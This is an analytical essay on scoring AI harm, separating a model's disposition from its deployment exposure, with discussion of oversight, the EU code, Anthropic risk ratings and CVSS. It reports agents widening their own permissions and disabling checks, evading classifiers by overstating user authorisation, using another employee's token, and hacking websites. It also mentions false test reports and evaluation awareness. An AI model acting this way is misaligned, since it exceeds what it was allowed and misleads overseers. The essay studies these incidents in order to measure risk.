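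The argument is plausible, but it rests on Anthropic's judgement, not on a measurement. Neither document estimates how much of the added risk comes from what the model can do and how much from the way people use it. In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", but this doesn't settle the question, because the reason it gave was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not wider use.

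Greater capability can also reduce exposure. Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and gave access only to selected partners. However, it weakened the safeguards for those partners by not letting its misuse classifiers block any exchanges, so that they could use that skill to defend their software.

A company's risk assessment may also rely on its customers remaining cautious. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the report aims to assess the expected total harm from the models it covers. According to the post, Anthropic considers outside use less risky partly because customers use the models more conservatively than its own staff do. That could change if customers come to trust the models as much as the staff do.

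### Do better models get more permissions and harder tasks?

Developers say that reliability would persuade them to give an agent more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) sorted developers' written answers to a question about granting agents more autonomy. About 66% mentioned reliability, which includes getting the work right and remembering the project's context. Only 34% mentioned limits such as permissions and approval checkpoints.

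This kind of trust comes mostly from ordinary work, while much of the harm may come from rare situations. A developer who has watched an agent fix 200 bugs may give it the password to a customer database because of that record. The developer has good evidence about how the agent fixes bugs, but little about what it would do with the password.

Trust only partly determines which permissions people give an agent, though. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners decided what to permit based on how familiar they were with the agent, but also on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were much more reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. If people keep refusing the most dangerous permissions however good the model gets,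 the feedback will be weaker for the worst harms than for moderate ones.

There is also some evidence that people are giving agents harder tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27%. Sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%, while sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake in a live system can do more damage than one in a draft, so the shift probably increased exposure. But the study didn't measure harm, and the users changed along with the models, so the shift may have come from better models, more experienced users, or new users with different work.

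### Do people supervise less closely?

People approve an agent's actions automatically more often as they gain experience with it. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder reports that this rose above 40% for people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people stop checking every step in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong.

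Some of the change may have nothing to do with trust. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some people may be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who dislike the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. The study compares users with different amounts of experience, not the same users with better and worse models. A test of the feedback would randomly assign people to a more or less reliable model and record how their supervision changed.

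Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment on how much protection human approval provides. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If human approval were the only safeguard, this loss of attention would raise q, the chance that a harmful action gets through, from about 83% to 95%. Expected harm would rise by only about 14%, because the testers already missed most harmful actions. Removing approval altogether would raise harm by about 16% compared with the average tester. Reduced attention to individual prompts therefore can't explain a large increase in harm, unless people are much more careful with their own projects than the testers were with an artificial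 one. People do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Reducing human supervision can make an agent safer if something better replaces it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, letting through about an eighth as many as the testers did. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

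Road safety researchers have long argued about a similar effect, *risk compensation*, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety standards had not reduced road deaths, because better protected drivers drove less carefully. However, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws had saved lives, and they saw no significant sign of compensation. People can respond to a safety improvement without cancelling its benefit. The successor to model B does more harm only because its users more than cancel its improvement, and none of the evidence on AI agents shows that users have done this.

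### Who does a lenient model attract?

A model that rarely refuses may attract people who want harmful help, because they can try several models and stay with one that complies. Suppose model X complies with half of harmful requests and model Y with one in 20. If a thousand people want harmful help, half start with each model, and everyone switches after each refusal until one complies, about 929 of them end up with model X and 71 with model Y.

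If each person then makes one more harmful request to the same model, X complies with about 464 and Y with about 4. X's compliance rate is 10 times Y's, but X gives 130 times as many harmful answers. A standardised comparison would find only the tenfold difference, which correctly measures disposition but greatly understates how much more harm X does.

The total effect of a change in disposition on a model's own score can also differ from its effect on the world. If model Y became stricter and complied with only one request in 100, it would give almost no harmful answers to these follow-up requests. But more people would settle on model X, and the two models' combined total would rise from 468 to 493. This rise depends on everyone trying until they succeed. In reality some people would give up, so a stricter model could still reduce the total. It is unclear how many people search like this,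 so the example shows how the mechanism works but not how strong it is.

### Are permissions the deployer's responsibility?

One could object that exposure shouldn't count against the model, because the deployer decides what the model may do. A hospital, for example, chooses whether to let a model prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. Counting exposure against the model would also penalise it for being trustworthy. A poor model that nobody trusts with anything important could get a better score than a good one that hospitals rely on.

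The objection is right about disposition, because the successor to model B is better behaved than model B whatever its customers decide. The objection is also right about the total effect when exposure doesn't depend on the model. For example, a law may fix the permissions of every model in a hospital, or a company may choose a product for its price and give it the same access it would give any other. Replacing one model with another then leaves the mix unchanged, so the total effect equals the controlled direct effect at that mix.

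But the deployer's choice is often a predictable response to the model. If Anthropic can foresee that customers will watch a reliable model less closely, then releasing such a model is one cause of the harm that follows, even if the customers are also to blame. The deployer may deserve all the blame for granting a reckless permission, but the model's good record is still one cause of that decision.

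The objection is even weaker when the deployer's consent is only nominal. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Consent can also rest on false information. A model that reports failed tests as passed may be given permissions that an honest model with the same skills wouldn't get, and that dishonesty is part of its disposition.

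Sometimes a model gains permissions that nobody granted. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes launched other agents with permission checks disabled. In other cases, it got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Because the model widened its own exposure, a test that treats permissions as fixed would miss this behaviour. A test can include it by giving every model the same *initial* permissions and recording what each one does to extend them.

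## Which decisions need the adjusted score, and which the unadjusted one?

Someone choosing between two models needs a different score from someone deciding whether to release one. This difference reflects an older dispute about whether safety is a property of a model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at the model alone. Their argument is mainly about misuse:

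1. Whether an output does harm often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model can't see that part, because a malicious user can leave it out of the request.
3. A model therefore can't refuse the harmful uses without also refusing harmless ones, so the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their best example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it points to. In the formula, π depends only on the situation x, and a marketer and a phisher who send the same request create the same x. If one request in 1,000 comes from a phisher, a model that refuses some of these requests will turn away 999 marketers for every phisher.

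Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the surrounding system or the deployment. He thinks blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful. His premise is about where to *improve* safety, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about where one can *assess* it. Both can be right, because training can make a model less likely to delete files even though nobody can say how much harm this prevents without knowing which files it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models isn't useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

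The premise about missing context has held up well for misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same problem and proposes checking who the user is, for example through an institutional affiliation. Anthropic similarly reserves Mythos for vetted organisations. Evidence has also grown that people can remove a model's trained refusals, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed with the philosopher Seth Lazar in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. These counts don't show how many people use the models or for what.

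The premise is much weaker for harm that the model initiates. When Mythos 5 used another employee's access token, no user had hidden anything from it, and it described the step as ethically questionable in its own reasoning. A better-behaved model could have stopped there. Mythos 5 also overstepped far more often than its successor in the same sandbox, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. Evaluation awareness may explain part of that gap, however.

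Rogue AI and malicious people using AI require different defences. An email scanner may stop a phisher, but it does nothing about an agent that misuses access its own company gave it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar nevertheless set harm from rogue AI aside, because they reasoned that society must prepare for malicious people with AI first and that alignment won't stop those people anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since shifted their view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which responds to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They now see lessons in both the alignment failure and the security failure, but still regard such incidents as mainly a security problem. They expect additional money to achieve more if companies spend it on *control* (security measures for AI agents) than on alignment. They also admit they paid too little attention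 to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

These concessions are mostly about the setting. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, which is plausible, but it also wouldn't have happened if the agents had no inclination to break in. Harm depends on the product of π and q, so reducing either to zero is enough to prevent it.

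A law teacher, commenting on the 2024 essay at AI as Normal Technology, objected that regulators require planes and drugs to be safe in ordinary use even though people can misuse them. "Ordinary use" works like a reference mix, because it lets a regulator judge the product without knowing what each buyer will do with it. π is a property of the model, though total expected harm is not, and a standardised score describes the model under stated conditions.

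### Six decisions

| Decision | Score needed | What goes wrong with another score |
|---|---|---|
| A developer compares training methods | Conditional rates behind the same safeguards | Crude rates credit the training with a change in users |
| A buyer chooses a model | A score standardised to the buyer's own mix | A public ranking may rest on a very different mix |
| A company approves a release | The change in total expected harm | A standardised score omits wider and riskier use |
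| A regulator sets duties | Totals and conditional rates | Either one alone lets some harmful models escape |
| An insurer sets a price | Total expected loss for each customer | Low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones |
| A developer publishes weights | Conditional rates without safeguards, and a range of totals | The hosted product's score counts filters that others can remove |

A developer comparing training methods should look at the separate rates before combining them. Suppose a new method halves model A's rate on risky requests from 400 to 200 per 100,000, but doubles its rate on ordinary ones from 1 to 2. The standardised score worsens from 1.4 to 2.2 on the consumer mix but improves from 40.9 to 21.8 on the specialist mix. From the separate rates, the developer can see that they should keep the part of the method that affects risky requests and fix the part that affects ordinary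 ones.

A buyer needs a single score because it has one deployment. A company that expects the consumer mix but relies on the earlier crude rates would choose model B and suffer more than twice the harm it would with model A. The company should also test both models with the permissions and safeguards it plans to use.

A release decision should also take into account the number of interactions. Both harm rates for model B's successor are half of model B's, but customers gave the successor riskier work. If model B had 100 million interactions a year and the successor has 200 million, expected harms rise from 3,970 to 12,700 a year.

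The company still has to ask what would have happened without the release. If the extra 100 million interactions would otherwise have gone to a rival that causes 8 harms per 100,000, the total without the release would have been 11,970 harms, and the release adds only 730. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison, which they call *marginal risk*. But every company could point to its rivals and conclude that its own release changes little, so a company should report the total as well as the difference.

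A regulator needs both total harms and conditional rates. Totals are a good basis for deciding which companies to supervise closely, and conditional rates for deciding what they must improve. Suppose one model causes 1 harm per 100,000 interactions and has a billion interactions, while another causes 40 per 100,000 and has a million. The first causes 10,000 harms and the second 400. A rule based only on rates would ignore the first model, even though it does 25 times as much harm. If the rule used only totals, the smaller company might never have to fix its much worse rate.

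An insurer pays for harms that actually occur, so it has to price the exposure. Suppose each harm costs $1,000 and two customers each have a million interactions with model A. The expected loss is $409,000 for the specialist deployment and about $14,000 for the consumer one. If the insurer charged both the average, $211,500, the consumer business would probably leave, and the insurer would keep a customer expected to cost nearly twice its premium. Conditional rates are still useful for pricing a new customer with no record of claims. If a thousand customers use the same weights, the insurer has to consider more than the expected loss, because a single flaw could lead to claims from all of them in the same week.

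Publishing weights is the hardest case because the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies or take them back. It should therefore test the weights without filters, test some altered copies, and estimate totals for several possible patterns of use. These estimates can also go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated vulnerability detection, but substantial risk of fake intimate images. By September 2026 they were calling cyberattacks by agents an urgent risk. A company that hosts its own model can respond to such a change by tightening its filters, but a developer that has published its weights can't add filters to copies people have already downloaded.

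### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A voluntary code from July 2025 describes one way to comply. In that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk.

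It gives 14 examples of capabilities, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, but no general definition. Propensities "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", which is close to disposition. It groups affordances with other sources of risk, which together cover "model configurations, model properties, and the context" in which a company puts the model on the market. Examples include access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and how many malicious people might misuse the model.

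Affordances therefore correspond roughly to exposure. The match isn't exact because the same list includes how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails, which depends partly on the model's weights.

The glossary gives "model" two meanings. When a company assesses systemic risk, the word generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. This meaning suits a total. When a company compares models, the word means a single version, which suits a comparison of conditional rates.

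Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe the model's expected use, the differences between versions, and the foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case for accepting the risk. Greater trust from customers could be one such condition.

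The thresholds are less balanced, because a company has to define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities but may choose whether to add propensities or risk estimates. Two equally capable models could therefore fall into the same tier even if one misbehaves ten times as often. Capabilities are a reasonable first filter, because a model that can't write a working exploit won't cause harm by writing one, but they don't show which of two capable models is safer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk and have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

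### Anthropic's separate ratings

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, on a different schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of Mythos 5, but rated the overall alignment risk as "very low", the same as for Fable 5.

The audit and the risk rating are consistent because they measure different things. The audit measures the model's behavior in a set of test situations. The risk rating concerns catastrophe, in a scenario that requires people to rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and can act on its own and conceal it. Reliance and access are part of the deployment setting, and they can grow while alignment improves, as they did with Mythos Preview.

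In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation in the report that its detailed claims still implied a very low risk, but that it chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty".

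According to thezvi, Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. The incidents are evidence about both the models' behaviour and Anthropic's ability to contain and monitor them, and they gave Anthropic good reason to doubt its own estimates.

The August report divides each risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that protections fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives a very small expected harm. thezvi accepts that the formula is correct by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. Uncertainty about the parts also compounds, so if each could be three times as high as estimated, the risk could be 27 times as high.

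The higher rating therefore doesn't show that Claude's disposition got worse. The set of models had also changed. The August report included "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic planned to use only internally. The labels are also coarse. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card, but without numbers a reader can't tell how far apart those two labels are.

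### How security teams score software flaws

Computer security has long separated a flaw from its setting. FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The *base score* covers features that stay the same wherever the software runs, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how badly a successful attack would damage the system. The *environmental score* adjusts the base score for one organisation's network. A third group of measures covers things that change over time, such as whether attackers have a working exploit.

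Suppose anyone on the internet can easily use a software flaw to take full control of a machine, without an account or help from a user. CVSS version 3.1 gives the flaw a base score of 9.8, which is critical. One company runs the software on a machine that attackers can't reach over a network, and nothing important depends on it. If the company enters local access only and low requirements for secrecy, accuracy and availability, the score for the same flaw falls to 6.6, which is medium.

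Public databases can give only the base score because they lack information about each user's network, and many organisations use only that score. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues objected that people widely treat it as a measure of risk, although it describes technical severity. They also found no adequate justification for the formula. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. To show what a score omits, version 4.0 (2023) labels it "CVSS-B" if it includes only the base measures and "CVSS-BTE" if it also includes threats and the environment.

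An AI score could use similar labels, but a single base number would be harder to defend than in CVSS, which scores one flaw at a time and assumes a reasonable worst case for its impact. A language model's harm rate varies across many kinds of situation, so a base number for the whole model would need a reference mix of situations. Reporting a separate rate for each kind avoids that, but the history of CVSS suggests that many users won't combine the rates themselves, which is a reason to also include a few combined scores.

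### What a report could contain

A useful report would state which configuration the testers used, the conditional rates for each kind of situation, the assumed exposure, and the totals for several deployments. For model A, the last two parts might look like this:

| Assumed deployment | Interactions | Risky share | Harms per 100,000 | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10 million | 0.1% | 1.4 | 140 |
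| Specialist | 1 million | 10% | 40.9 | 409 |
| Specialist, with a filter that stops half the harm from risky requests | 1 million | 10% | 20.9 | 209 |

A buyer with a different mix could redo the calculation using the conditional rates of 1 and 400. A real report would also need margins of error, separate figures for harms of different severity, and the share of test runs that the model identified as possible tests.

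A developer could test a heavily protected version of a model and sell one with weaker safeguards under the same name. Testing the weights both with and without safeguards would make this harder, as would repeating the tests on the product customers receive. The EU's code already calls for giving some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, except for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

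Developers have more ways to manipulate conditional rates. The developer chooses the categories, so it could mix nine ordinary requests with every risky one and report a rate of 41 instead of 400. It could also train the model on the test questions, pick a lenient judge, or make the model refuse almost everything. Publishing refusal rates for harmless requests would expose the excessive refusals. To prevent the other tricks, an outside body would have to set the categories and keep some of the questions secret. Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to have outsiders run misuse tests: a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has an incentive not to look.

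The assumed exposure is the easiest part of the score to manipulate, because nobody can check a forecast on the day of release. If the developer of model A assumes that 0.1% of requests will be risky and the true share is 1%, the real harm rate will be about 3.6 times the published one. The developer can defend almost any figure if the product is new. Regulators could require it to publish the actual mix of requests alongside the forecast after six months, so that a company's repeated optimistic assumptions would be on record.

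A developer could use honest rates and assumptions and still choose which totals to show. It might leave out the specialist deployment, or report only the marginal risk relative to an unusually dangerous rival. Requiring every company to use the same fixed set of deployments would prevent much of this, but it would also give companies a reason to tune their models to those deployments. Such tuning would help them less if the regulator added one deployment of its choice after the model was finished. This would take little extra work, because the report would already contain the conditional rates needed for the calculation.
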